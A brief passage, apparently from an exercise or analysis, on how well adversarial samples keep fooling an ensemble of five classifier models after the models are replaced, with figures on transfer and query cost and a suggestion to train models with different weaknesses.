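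Replacing the models stops some samples from working again, but 88% still work, and the query attack needs only eight more queries than it does against a fixed model. Since 450 of the 1,000 samples fool all five models, the company might do better to use the 12 hours of daily training to find models with different weaknesses.
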